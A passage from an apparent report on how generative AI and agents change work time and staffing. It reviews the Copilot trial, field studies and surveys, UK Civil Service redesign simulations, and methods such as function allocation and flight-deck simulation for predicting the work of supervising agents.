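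*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence on what people do with saved time. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms randomly gave about half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant could summarise email chains and meetings, draft text and answer questions about documents, inside programs the workers already used. The researchers tracked each worker for six months using the records those programs keep.

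| Hours per week | Average before | Change for everyone given access | Estimated change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Working in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |

Regular users are people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The method attributes the whole saving to them, so 3.56 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time. The first estimate, about 15 minutes a day, doesn't depend on the assumption that only regular users saved time.

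Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before. They didn't become the main author of significantly more documents, although they seem to have finished shared documents sooner. Dillon and colleagues conclude that people changed how they did their own work but did not take on different responsibilities.

Subtracting the small increases in meetings and Word from the regular users' saving on email leaves about three hours a week unexplained. Dillon and colleagues report that these workers gained nearly four hours of "concentration time", which they define as blocks of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email activity. That could include time spent on careful analysis or at the gym, and the researchers did not see the content of anyone's work.

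The trial gives the stretching law little support, at least over six months. None of the volumes the trial measured rose much, and nearly a quarter of the time saved on email had previously been spent outside working hours. But the workers may have filled the saved time with tasks the programs didn't record.

### Why giving individuals access may change so little

One of the two explanations Dillon and colleagues offer for the difference between email and meetings is demand. When a task becomes quicker, people may do it in less time or do more of it. Few people want to answer more email, so faster email saves time. But automatically summarized meetings may become better for brainstorming, and people may move work into them. The time saved and the time added could then cancel out.

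The other explanation is that some changes require coordination. A specialist can change how they handle email alone, but can't shorten the Monday meeting unless the other people in it agree. They also need a manager to hand installations to a technician or take over network faults from another team. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, and few companies had a plan for reorganising work around AI.

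Dillon and colleagues favour coordination as the explanation. They found no significant change in time spent in recurring meetings, but people with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could do on their own. However, workers with more colleagues who had Copilot did not change their habits significantly more than the others. This was a weak test, because even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had access on average. Their companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that about as many firms had significant falls in meeting time as significant rises. An average near zero can therefore hide real changes in both directions, and both explanations may be partly right.

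The size of the saving probably matters too. Fifteen minutes a day, saved two or three minutes at a time, is enough to make a day less hurried but hard to turn into a new project. A manager could combine these minutes by moving a whole task from one person to another, but nobody in the trial had that job.

Later survey evidence looks similar. Kemp (2026) reports in Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

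### More work at one technology company

A 2026 field study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found results closer to what Woods would expect. Ye spent eight months observing a US technology company with 200 employees, where staff had broad access to AI tools. She was regularly on site, sat in on meetings, and asked people in more than 40 interviews what they now attempted and how they felt at the end of the day.

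In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business, Ye described three ways work had intensified, often without anyone asking for it. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have tried. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled what used to be pauses. They also worked on several things at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or attended a meeting.

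Ye thinks such effort can become compulsory. Someone produces more because it is exciting, colleagues and managers get used to the higher output, and the person has to keep it up. The employees she interviewed spoke of momentum while working with AI, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole.

This kind of study is useful for showing how work intensifies, which Microsoft's usage records could not show, but it is much weaker evidence of how much of the intensification AI causes. Ranganathan and Ye studied one technology company without a comparison group, and they described the research as still in progress. Staff at such a company may be unusually keen to experiment, and deadlines or growth could also have made them busier.

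Data from more workplaces show a similar pattern. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) describes an analysis of 9,140 office workers by ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees. AI users' working days were up to 90 minutes longer than those of other workers. But long days may lead to AI use rather than result from it, because people with too much to do have more reason to try AI.

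The Berkeley findings are compatible with those of the 66-firm trial. Most of the trial's participants worked among colleagues without Copilot, and the tool mainly responded to requests. At Ye's company, AI was widely available and some employees ran several agents at once. When everyone can do more, everyone may be expected to do more. The studies also measured different things. A worker could spend less time on email in the evening and still send more prompts.

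### Hours that nobody would have worked

Much of the additional work is new rather than old work done faster. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) surveyed Microsoft developers in August 2026 about what AI let them do at work that they couldn't do before. They analysed 331 answers with the help of three AI models.

| What the developers described | Share of answers |
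|---|---|
| Doing familiar work faster | 45.0% |
| Work that had needed skills, knowledge or capacity they lacked | 24.2% |
| Work they could have done but had never started | 12.7% |
| New work created by AI, such as directing agents | 12.4% |
| No specific task | 5.7% |

One developer spent an hour writing a script with AI to make tedious updates to some web pages. Making the updates by hand would have taken 80 hours, and writing the script without AI would have taken about 30, too many to justify. The developer called this a saving of 80 hours but added, "I never would have done those 80 hours". The updates may be worth a lot to the company, but the developer had one hour less for other work that week.

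Other developers' answers match other rows of the opening table. One had started investigating three or four approaches before choosing one, which is a gain in quality. Another spent most of their time testing and reviewing what agents produced. A third worked on two or three problems at once while waiting for AI to respond, much as Ye's employees did.

Only about 9% of the 4,000 developers invited took part, and the question asked specifically for new abilities, so the survey probably overstates how common such abilities are. Even so, the largest group described doing the same work faster. The percentages are shares of answers and don't measure how anyone's hours were divided.

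In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 of its own engineers and researchers how much of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. They estimated 27%, including data dashboards, extra experiments, documentation and small repairs to badly organised code. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so roughly 16% of all their work may not have been done without it.

For most kinds of task, the engineers reported spending slightly less time but producing much more. Some spent longer because they had to clean up Claude's code or kept working on problems they would once have abandoned. Anthropic says it can't tell from its data where the saved time went. The answers weren't anonymous, came partly from volunteers and concerned the employer's own product, so the 27% figure is a rough guess. Wilmers and colleagues found that by 2026, managing agents and attending meetings were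 taking up more of the staff's attention.

New work can also create later obligations. Huxiu describes a law firm's operations director who planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but decided against it because somebody would have to maintain it. Ready-made software cost only $30 to $100 a month.

### What this means for staffing plans

Companies often estimate savings by taking the time that AI-assisted work would have needed by hand and subtracting the time people actually spent on it. This counts new work as if it had replaced old work. The hours really freed are

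time the old work took by hand − time people now spend on all AI-assisted work.

Suppose a department uses AI to complete work that would have taken 100 hours by hand, and its staff spend 40 hours instructing the AI and checking and correcting its output. The usual estimate is a saving of 60 hours. But if 27 of the 100 hours are for work that nobody would have done without AI, the staff would otherwise have worked only 73 hours, so the department has freed 33.

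Even hours that are free at first may not stay free. Suppose the manager of the seven specialists leaves the next vacancy empty because of the 42 hours saved each week. By then, the specialists are spending half of those hours on faults they used to postpone. The company loses 40 hours of work a week but has only 21 to spare, so the remaining six specialists have to drop 19 hours of work. Late repairs draw complaints from users, so the specialists may instead read fewer of the agent's answers, which nobody would complain about. The seven spent 28 hours a week on that checking, and if all the cuts fell there, about two-thirds of it would disappear.

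The company can avoid this by deciding what the hours are for before it switches on the agent. It might assign 20 of the 42 hours to postponed faults and eight to training, and leave 14 unassigned so that the specialists can cope with busy days and sometimes go home early. An analyst simulating the new arrangement, as with the British civil service teams, also needs to specify how the hours will be used.

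The specialists should have a say in the plan, partly because the company needs them to report their hours honestly. If they are given six hours of extra cases whenever they report saving six hours, they will learn not to report the time they save. Ye also suggests holding back updates that aren't urgent and protecting time to concentrate and to talk to colleagues, which would make it harder for new requests to fill every gap.

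After three months, the manager can compare the plan with what the specialists did. If the unassigned hours are no longer free, the manager should be able to tell from the records whether they went to new requests, correcting the agent or something else. A company that still wants to cut a post can then choose which of this work to give up.

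## Predicting the changes before deployment by analysis

Suppose the help desk's first agent has worked well and the manager wants a second one, which would watch the company's systems day and night and restart any service that fails. The seven specialists together spend 56 hours a week on this work. The manager wants to know how many of those hours the agent would save, but can't measure this yet because nobody at the company has worked with such an agent.

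In 2000, David Woods and Sidney Dekker discussed this difficulty as the "envisioned world problem". A designer can study how people work today, but the new technology will change that work, including what counts as expertise and how things go wrong.

People planning the same system expect different results from it. The manager expects specialists to have more time for harder faults, the finance director expects a smaller team, and the specialists expect to be called at three in the morning. Their predictions are also vague. For example, "The agent will watch the systems" doesn't specify who gets the alert when a restart doesn't work. The planners rarely have evidence of what happened when others made a similar change, yet they tend to be sure that the system will have the effects they predict and no others. This overconfidence is especially harmful because someone who is sure of the outcome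 has no reason to fill in the details or look for evidence.

Many teams build the technology before finding out what work people will do with it. An American programme to automate air traffic control ran for 14 years and cost about $5 billion without going into service. One explanation is that its planners never properly defined the work controllers would do with it.

Describing the future work first is usually safer, since some of it is predictable. People planning a Mars mission may not know which computers the crew will use, but they know that a radio message will take between 4 and 20 minutes to arrive, so the crew will have to handle urgent problems without waiting for advice from Earth. The help desk has similar constraints. Whichever agent the company buys, payroll will still run on the last working day of the month, and only the network team will be allowed to change the firewall.

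### A procedure for predicting the new week

An analyst can work from the present tasks to the future ones in seven steps.

1. List every task with its weekly hours and its by-products, meaning whatever people get from the task besides its official result.
2. Mark the tasks, or parts of tasks, that the agent would take.
3. Find out who relied on the by-products of those tasks, and decide how to replace them.
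4. Add the hours for instructing, checking, supervising, taking over and handing work to other people.
5. Write down who will have the authority for each action and who will answer for it. Where these differ, allow time for monitoring.
6. Regroup the tasks into roles.
7. Compare the hours of work with the hours available, on a normal day and on a bad one.

To find the by-products, the analyst asks who would notice if the specialists stopped watching the systems.

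| By-product of watching the systems | Who relies on it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is slow today | All seven specialists, when they diagnose faults | A ten-minute briefing each morning |
| Knowing what normal readings look like | Whoever takes over from the agent | Four hours a week of watching by hand, in rotation |
| Early warning that payroll is running late | The finance manager | An automatic message |

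The analyst then estimates the new work. All these hours are invented.

| New work for the team | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Revising the agent's instructions | 3 |
| Checking the alerts it has closed | 8 |
| Supervising it during the day | 5 |
| Taking over (six cases of an hour and a half) | 9 |
| Writing up cases for the network team | 3 |
| Morning briefings | 6 |
| Watching by hand to stay in practice | 4 |
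| Total | 38 |

Supervision is needed because the agent will decide when to restart a service, but the specialist on duty is responsible for any work that users lose. Once the new work is counted, the agent would save 18 hours a week rather than 56. Even that saving depends on the estimates, and it would disappear if the new work took 50% longer than expected. The break-even condition for delegating one report applies here to a whole team.

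To regroup the tasks, the analyst might create a duty role that rotates among the specialists weekly. The role would take about 33 hours a week and include everything in the table except the other six people's briefings. It is coherent and keeps everyone in practice, but it leaves the duty specialist only about seven hours for anything else.

After the first agent arrived, the seven specialists had 238 hours of work a week. With the second, they would have 220 hours, or 44 a day. On a bad day, perhaps after a power cut, the agent might hand over twelve cases instead of the usual one or two.

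| | Hours of work | Seven specialists (56 hours) | Six specialists (48 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 44.0 | 12.0 spare | 4.0 spare |
| Bad day | 60.2 | 4.2 short | 12.2 short |
| Bad day, postponing installations | 53.2 | 2.8 spare | 5.2 short |
| Bad day, postponing installations and all checking | 46.0 | 10.0 spare | 2.0 spare |

A manager who looked only at the normal day would conclude that six people are enough. Six people could finish the bad day's work only if they checked neither agent's work. But that is when the agents face unusual conditions and are probably most likely to be wrong.

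The estimates of new work are the weakest part of the procedure. It helps somewhat if several people write down their own figures before they discuss them. If one specialist expects two takeovers a week and another expects twenty, they are imagining different agents, and it is better to find that out before buying one. The analyst can also work out which figures would change the decision. Here the hours for takeovers and checking matter most, so the company should measure those first, in a trial or a computer simulation of the work.

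### Requirements for a division of work

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, reviewed earlier research, much of it on aviation, and derived five requirements that an analyst can use to judge a draft allocation of tasks. Every person or machine must be capable of each task it receives. It must also be capable of all its tasks together. The team must be able to manage the coordination that the allocation creates. The allocation must suit the way the work unfolds over time. Finally, designers must choose it deliberately, rather than automate whatever they can and leave people the rest.

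The Fitts list addresses only whether each task suits the person or machine that receives it. Feigh and Pritchett think designers judge machines more leniently than people even on this point. Designers consider whether a colleague can be held responsible for the outcome of a task, but often ask only whether a machine can carry it out under expected conditions.

Tasks that are manageable one at a time can be too much together, even if the overload lasts only a few minutes. When an air traffic controller changes a flight's route, the crew may have to reprogram the autoflight system, reply to the controller and find new charts, all at once. Their average workload for the flight can still be low. The help desk's daily totals don't show this problem either. If all twelve takeovers arrive at nine o'clock, the seven specialists can start on seven of them, and the other five wait an hour and a half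 even if the specialists set aside all other work.

Timing can cause trouble even when nobody is overloaded. On some flights the pilot controls the aircraft's pitch with the control column while an autothrottle controls the engines. A change of speed also changes the pitch, so the pilot has to compensate whenever the autothrottle acts. At the help desk, the agent might restart a server while a specialist is reading its error messages, and erase the evidence, even though both would be doing their own tasks correctly. An analyst could find this conflict, which a table of hours would not show, by asking what a person might be doing to the same system each time the agent acts.

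The requirements don't determine which allocation to choose, since several might meet them all, and they set no threshold for how much coordination is reasonable. They work better as questions to ask about a draft than as a scored test. Feigh and Pritchett want designers to ask them early because an allocation is easy to change before anyone has built the software and screens. Later, a company is more likely to keep the design and add procedures and training. Feigh and Pritchett also accept that many problems appear only in a simulation or in real operation, which limits what analysis can predict.

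### Who could help with each step

Interdependence analysis, a method from research on robots that work with people, is more specific about coordination. The analyst breaks each task into steps and lists the capacities each step needs, such as information, skill or judgement. For each capacity, they use colours to record who could perform the step and who could support them.

For the performer, green means they can do the task, yellow means they can do it but not fully reliably, orange means they can do part of it, and red means they can't do it. For the supporter, the colours describe the help they could give. Green means their help would make the work more efficient, yellow means it would make the work more reliable, orange means it is indispensable, and red means they can't help. Here is an invented row for the help desk's second agent.

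| Step | Capacity needed | Option 1: agent performs | Option 1: specialist supports | Option 2: specialist performs | Option 2: agent supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a failed service | Judging whether users would lose unsaved work | Yellow: misses some users | Yellow: knows who is working late | Green | Green: lists open sessions in seconds |

Filling in the row shows that the agent could do the restart alone but would do it more reliably with the specialist's help. To help, the specialist must be able to see that a restart is coming, when it will happen, and which users the agent has found, and must have a way to stop it. The designer can therefore ask for a notice, a fixed delay of perhaps two minutes, and a cancel button.

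This kind of help is optional, so a designer who looks only for tasks the agent can't do will overlook it. The method also partly answers de Winter and Dodou's complaint that engineers can't work out what to build from theories that treat people and machines as teammates.

This analysis is laborious, though. If a job has sixteen tasks, each needing four capacities, and the analyst considers two options for each, the table contains 256 colours. Each colour is a judgement, and "not fully reliable" could mean one mistake in ten or one in a thousand. It makes sense to analyse only the steps where a mistake would have serious consequences, or where the agent and a person will work on the same thing.

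### What workers say when someone asks

Workers know things about their tasks that an analyst can't get from a job description. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks they did themselves. The Stanford researchers took the tasks from the O*NET database and kept only those that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, each participant talked about their work in a short recorded interview. They then considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether automating it might threaten their job, before rating from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do the task completely.

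The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. Few tasks drew strong reactions, with 7.1% averaging 4 or more and 6.2% averaging 2 or less. When workers gave a rating of 3 or more, they most often said that automation would free their time for more valuable work (69.4% of these responses). They also cited repetitiveness (46.6%), the chance to improve quality (46.6%) and stress (25.5%).

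These answers would have been hard to guess from how people already used AI. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude in the winter of 2024–25. A company that asked only its most enthusiastic AI users which tasks to automate could easily miss the people who most want help.

In the recorded interviews, 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their work. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or capable enough, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% thought it lacked human qualities their work needed. An employer can treat such doubts partly as predictions. A worker who doesn't trust the agent will probably check everything it does, and the analyst should allow time for that.

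Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts judge what agents could do, with at least two experts on each task. Comparing these ratings with the workers' shows which tasks workers want automated and agents can already do, which they want automated but agents can't yet do, and which agents can do but workers don't want automated. The experts gave their ratings in the first half of 2025, so many are probably out of date. The workers' preferences may have lasted better, although preferences also change once people have tried a capable agent.

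Participants also rated how involved people should be on a five-level "Human Agency Scale", which runs from an agent that handles the task alone to one that can't function without continuous human involvement. An equal partnership was the most common choice in 45.2% of occupations, and workers generally chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues treat the workers' ratings as the level they desire, but the question asked how much collaboration would be needed to complete the task effectively, which is closer to a judgement about the technology than a wish. Some of the gap may exist because workers knew little about what agents could do, or because the experts knew little about the tasks.

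The average ratings can also hide disagreement. If five specialists rate a task 1 and five rate it 5, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had rated it 3. The survey covered whether people enjoyed a task, but not what they learned from it or who depended on them for it. An analyst at the help desk could also ask people what they would stop knowing if they stopped doing the task, and who would call them to complain.

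### 2.7 million tasks from British job adverts

Interviews and tables suit one help desk, but for an organisation with half a million employees, researchers have tried using language models for much of the analysis. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) studied the UK Civil Service using 283,484 job adverts from 2018 to 2026. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted 2,729,344 tasks from the adverts. It and seven other models then scored each task's exposure from 0 to 1, as the share of its content that current AI systems could perform.

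The average role scored 0.36. Most of the variation (65%) was between tasks within the same role, while profession and grade together explained only 4%. Two civil servants with the same profession and grade may therefore have very different amounts of work that an agent could do. Predicting changes from job titles would miss nearly all of this variation, which is a good reason to begin by listing tasks.

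Fifteen specialists in AI tools for the Civil Service scored 71 of the tasks, and their average scores correlated strongly with the models' averages (0.89). The specialists agreed much less with one another. Older versions of two of the models gave scores about 0.1 lower and ranked the roles rather differently, so a company that bases a five-year plan on such scores should expect to redo the scoring.

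Multiplying each role's exposure by its salary gives £7.5 billion, out of a total salary bill of £21.1 billion. Ledingham and colleagues warn that this figure measures how much work is technically exposed, not how much money would be saved. They also found that, in the second year after ChatGPT's release, departments advertised about 10% fewer posts in kinds of work whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. Nobody recorded which departments were using AI, so something else may have caused the fall.

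### What a model proposed for 10,000 roles

Ledingham and colleagues then simulated redesigns of 10,000 roles with high average exposure and a mixture of more and less exposed tasks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each advert and its task list, but not the exposure scores. The model removed tasks that it judged AI could now do, wrote a replacement for each one, and proposed extra work if this freed any time. The results that follow describe the model's proposals, which no department carried out and no manager or jobholder reviewed.

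The model changed at least one task in 96% of the roles but replaced only 12% of all tasks. Two-thirds of the replacement tasks explicitly involved reviewing, validating or checking something AI had produced. The table shows four of the study's ten categories of work, with the percentages also converted into hours. The other six each changed by less than two percentage points.

| Kind of work | Share of time before | Share after | Hours in a 37-hour week |
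|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 30.0% | 24.6% | 11.1 → 9.1 |
| Assurance, such as checking and quality control | 8.7% | 14.5% | 3.2 → 5.4 |
| Analysis and reporting | 13.8% | 13.5% | 5.1 → 5.0 |
| Dealing with stakeholders | 10.5% | 10.5% | 3.9 → 3.9 |

So the average jobholder would exchange about two hours of administration for two hours of checking. The simulation freed time in only about half the roles, with an average of 2.7 hours a week in each. Averaged over all 10,000 roles, that is about 80 minutes, or less than 4% of the week, even though nearly half of the work in these jobs was exposed, so exposure was a very poor guide to how much time the redesign would free.

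The model filled most of the freed time with routine reporting and monitoring, such as keeping trackers, writing regular summaries and sampling cases for quality checks. These added tasks scored 0.55 for exposure, compared with 0.41 for the tasks the jobholders kept, so the model tended to give people new work that AI could soon take over again. Workers in the Stanford survey wanted automation so that they could do more valuable work, but the model was not instructed to assign more valuable work.

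In a second version, the researchers told the model to add only work that AI couldn't already do well. The share of extra tasks involving direct contact with people, such as coaching or meeting stakeholders, rose from 23% to 44%. Average exposure across whole roles hardly changed, because the extra work took only about 3% of working time. Still, the comparison suggests that an employer who wants freed time spent on contact with the public or on training should say so before the redesign begins.

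Some of the rise in assurance may not be real. A model can turn "write the monthly report" into "review the AI-written monthly report" without knowing anything about the job, and it made much the same change in every profession. The hours are also rough, because Ledingham and colleagues assumed that adverts list the most time-consuming tasks first and that each task takes three-quarters as long as the one before. They estimated the time for a replacement task from where it would rank in the list, rather than by timing the checking. Adverts are also meant to attract applicants and often leave out routine administration.

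The choice of model matters too. In a pilot with 100 roles, the researchers ran the same procedure with GPT-OSS-120b instead of Claude. It replaced nearly twice as many tasks, and its new tasks were hardly less exposed than the old ones. Ledingham and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model's poorer redesigns. They may be right, but without real redesigned jobs for comparison, the gap could also reflect different predictions about how jobs will change rather than a difference in quality.

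The shift from doing to checking agrees with what software developers described in earlier studies, so the direction of the change is plausible. The figure of two hours a week is a guess that a department could test.

### What a model proposed for 80 teams

Changing one role at a time does not account for colleagues, so the researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 redesign whole teams. They assumed each team would lose one post. The model chose which role would lose the post, marked other tasks for automation and regrouped the remaining work into roles that fitted the available hours. It then filled the spare time with work it classed as still needing a person.

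The results cover 80 teams with 1,256 posts. The assumption removed 80 posts (6.4%), but it reduced the number of distinct roles by 17.7%, from 603 to 496. In 66 teams, the model merged at least two roles, mostly of similar seniority.

| Seniority | Posts before | Posts after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 264 | 228 | −13.6% |
| Middle | 718 | 670 | −6.7% |
| Senior | 274 | 278 | +1.5% |

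The model never removed a post from a senior role, even though 54 of the teams had one. Its usual justification was that the role it cut had little decision-making authority or overlapped with a colleague's. This is sensible for a single team, but if every team followed it, the Civil Service would have fewer junior posts in which to train its future senior staff. When the model is given one team at a time, nothing prompts it to account for this.

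Merging the roles looks easier in the simulation than it would be in an office. The researchers assumed a person could take over a colleague's tasks and do them equally fast, and they counted no time for coordination. They also report mainly on the 80 of 106 teams where the regrouped work fitted into the remaining hours. The results therefore can't show how often a team could manage with one fewer person.

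The redesigned teams also have almost no spare time. Together, the posts that left and the tasks that were automated took away 14.3% of the original hours, but the model added back half of that, and 39% of its additions involved checking automated output or handling exceptions. The 1,176 remaining people had 296 unassigned hours a week, or 15 minutes each. These teams would have to drop some work when part of the automation fails or a colleague is ill. The staffing looks efficient because the researchers compared the work with the hours available in an average week.

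### One civil servant's week

Ledingham and colleagues follow one role through both simulations. The role is in a team that analyses data about a department's own staff, such as pay, absence and recruitment. The jobholder produces regular reports, works with the people who use them, and helps to build automated tools. The model's role redesign covered only this job. The team redesign also removed a colleague's analyst post, leaving seven people instead of eight.

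| Weekly hours | Advert | Role redesign | Team redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing regular reports | 11.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking or interpreting AI-written reports | 0 | 3.56 | 3.00 |
| Dealing with customers, stakeholders and senior leaders | 19.52 | 19.52 | 19.52 |
| Specifying and building automated tools | 6.23 | 6.23 | 6.23 |
| Other work the model added | 0 | 7.50 | 8.00 |
| Total | 37.00 | 36.81 | 36.75 |

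The decimals come from the formula for the order of tasks in the advert, not from a timesheet.

The role redesign added planning the team's future products, a weekly audit of data quality, research sessions with users and trying out a new method of analysis. When the researchers asked for work that AI couldn't already do well, the model generated a version with meetings to find out what managers needed, workshops on understanding data, a review of the automated system's ethics and data quality, and contact with similar teams elsewhere. Both versions added 7.5 hours of work.

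The team redesign divided its eight hours a week equally among four activities: approving sensitive statistics before release, explaining odd results, coaching colleagues to question the dashboards, and spending more time presenting findings to senior leaders. For the first activity, the model made the jobholder the named approver of figures on pay and diversity.

The seven-step procedure reveals several things that the simulation left out. Someone has to write and update the instructions for the automated reports, and this role has no hours for that. Compiling the reports by hand also had by-products, such as a chance to notice errors in the data. One of the errors the jobholder is supposed to catch, according to the model, is an apparent jump in resignations caused by a mistake in loading the data. A person who loads and combines the data every month might notice this immediately. Someone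 who sees only the finished report has to suspect it first, and the model could not have inferred from the advert where that suspicion used to come from.

Three hours may also be too few to check reports that took more than eleven to produce. Doctors who checked AI-drafted replies still had to read the patient's record, and the jobholder may likewise have to go back to the staff data. If checking took five hours instead of three, the week would come to 38.75 hours. If the automated reporting failed for a week, someone would need up to 11.25 hours to do it by hand, and the jobholder has only 15 minutes free. The model also removed the post of the analyst who could most easily have helped.

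An hour-long interview with the jobholder would probably correct several of these figures. The researchers didn't interview jobholders, partly because identifying them would have made the data less anonymous. A department redesigning its own team doesn't have that problem, so it could use the model's proposal as a first draft, show the table to the jobholder and ask which rows are wrong.

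## Testing the predictions by simulation and trial use

Someone has to simulate the work over time on a computer, and then try it with people, to find in advance the problems that the table of hours for the help desk's second agent doesn't show. The takeovers might all arrive at once, or the agent might restart a server while a specialist is reading its error messages. The table also allows eight hours a week for checking the alerts the agent has closed, but specialists under pressure from a queue of waiting cases will probably stop checking them.

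### A simulated descent into Los Angeles

Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation* describes a simulation that a Georgia Tech team, including Feigh and Pritchett, developed with NASA funding between 2006 and 2010. The team compared ways of dividing work between an airline pilot and the automation during descent and approach, usually the hardest phases to fly well. Each simulated flight starts at 31,000 feet and ends at 150 feet, just short of a runway at Los Angeles. A normal flight takes nearly 28 minutes.

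The model breaks the work into actions, such as extending the flaps or entering a new altitude. Each action reads some values in the environment, such as the airspeed, and may change others. The model also records who carries out the action, who is responsible for it, how long it takes, how important it is and when it is next due. The computer keeps all the actions in one list, runs the one that is due first, works out when it will be due again and puts it back in the list.

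Some due times depend on the flight. A careful pilot looks at the route again after the time it would take to reach the next waypoint (a fixed point on the route) at the aircraft's maximum speed. At a maximum speed of 360 knots, the pilot waits five minutes when the waypoint is 30 nautical miles away and one minute when it is six nautical miles away.

Delegating a task adds new actions. A pilot who controls the speed directly has one thing to do, but a pilot who leaves it to the autopilot has to enter a target speed and check that the aircraft follows it. Johnson calls these added actions "teamwork", and they correspond to the help desk's instructing and supervising.

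The simulated pilot can carry out only a limited number of actions at once. When a more important action comes up, the pilot delays or interrupts a less important one and returns to it later. Monitoring usually has a low priority, so the pilot drops it first.

The team varied four things.

| What varied | Settings |
|---|---|
| Function allocation | *Highly automated*: air traffic instructions go straight to the flight computer |
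| | *Mostly automated*: the pilot receives the instructions and programs the computer |
| | *Mixed*: the pilot sets altitude and speed targets, and the computer manages the route |
| | *Mostly manual*: the pilot sets all the targets, and the autopilot follows them |
| Pilot's behaviour | *Opportunistic*: does only what is immediately necessary |
| | *Tactical*: also checks things at regular intervals |
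| | *Strategic*: looks ahead and checks when something is likely to change |
| Scenario | Normal descent, late permission to descend, unexpected change of route, or unexpected tailwind |
| Actions the pilot can have under way | 3, 7 or 50 (in effect, no limit) |

In a tailwind, a strategic pilot managing the descent checks it at least every 15 seconds and a tactical pilot every 60 seconds, while an opportunistic pilot corrects only the heading. The normal descent had one version and each other scenario had three, which made 360 flights, or 90 for each allocation. No real aircraft yet used the highly automated allocation.

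### What the simulation showed

The team used eight kinds of measure. One was taskload, the amount of work demanded of the pilot rather than how heavy it feels. The others covered how coherent the pilot's and the automation's shares of the work were, mismatches between authority and responsibility, interruptions, how often conditions exceeded what the automation could handle, whether the allocation suited the pilot's way of working, how predictable the work was, and how well the flight went. The table gives some of the results.

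| | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's actions per flight, with no limit on taskload | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions the automation performs but the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Functions that belong wholly to one side | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Interruptions during checklists and briefings, per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
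| Seconds more than 400 feet off the planned descent, after late permission | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 |

The mixed allocation created the most work because the pilot had to enter targets, as in manual flight, and also monitor the automation, as in automated flight. The durations of the pilot's actions added up to 2,396 seconds per flight, compared with 1,607 under the highly automated allocation. A designer who automates only half of a job out of caution could therefore leave people busier than either extreme would. The highly automated and mostly manual allocations did not differ significantly in taskload, because monitoring had replaced much of the hands-on work.

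Much of that monitoring came from mismatches. In the highly automated allocation, the automation managed the route, the vertical profile and communication with air traffic control, but the pilot was still responsible for all three. Opportunistic pilots dropped the monitoring that was supposed to make this allocation safe, and other pilots dropped it when they reached their taskload limit. The number of mismatches depends on the team's assumption that a certified autopilot is responsible for its own control of heading, airspeed and vertical speed. If the pilot is responsible for those too, each count rises by three, but the order of the allocations stays the same.

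The automation interrupted a checklist or briefing about once in five flights under the two more automated allocations, and about once per flight under the others. Most of the difference seems to come from one message, an instruction to add drag that appears when the aircraft is 10 knots too fast. It appeared less often under the more automated allocations because the automation kept closer to the planned speed.

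No allocation worked best in every scenario. When permission to descend came late, the two most manual allocations led to fewer violations of altitude and speed restrictions, because the pilot could command a steep descent directly. In a tailwind, the two most automated allocations did better, because the computer adjusted its targets continuously. Thrust and time to landing hardly differed between allocations. A designer who tested only the normal descent would have missed the most important differences.

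Some of these results follow from the model's assumptions. The flight computer limits how fast the aircraft descends unless the pilot overrides it, and the team assumed that the pilot would not notice this limit, so the automated aircraft was almost bound to descend too slowly. In the tailwind scenario, strategic pilots using the mostly manual allocation broke more restrictions than less careful pilots did. Johnson suggests that the strategic pilots' aircraft arrived early and levelled off to wait for an instruction. The simulated controller followed a fixed timetable, whereas a real one might have given the instruction sooner.

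The model's pilot is also unusually dependable, never forgetting an interrupted task and behaving in the same mode for the whole flight, even as the pressure rises. The model can only produce responses that someone wrote into it in advance, so it can't show what a pilot would do in a situation nobody has thought of. The unusual scenarios did not increase taskload overall, but the team had not described everything a pilot might do in them.

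Johnson treats the measures as validated because they reproduced problems already known from real cockpits. The team knew about those problems when it built the model, so this is a fairly weak test. Johnson also recommends comparing the results with data from people in flight simulators and real operations, which would be a much stronger test.

A help desk can start with a simpler simulation that replays last year's alerts, assumes the agent hands one in ten over to staff, and shows how long the queue gets on the worst mornings. If the queue is manageable at one in ten but payroll alerts wait for hours at one in six, the manager knows to measure the share of handovers first in a trial.

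### People working with a simulated agent

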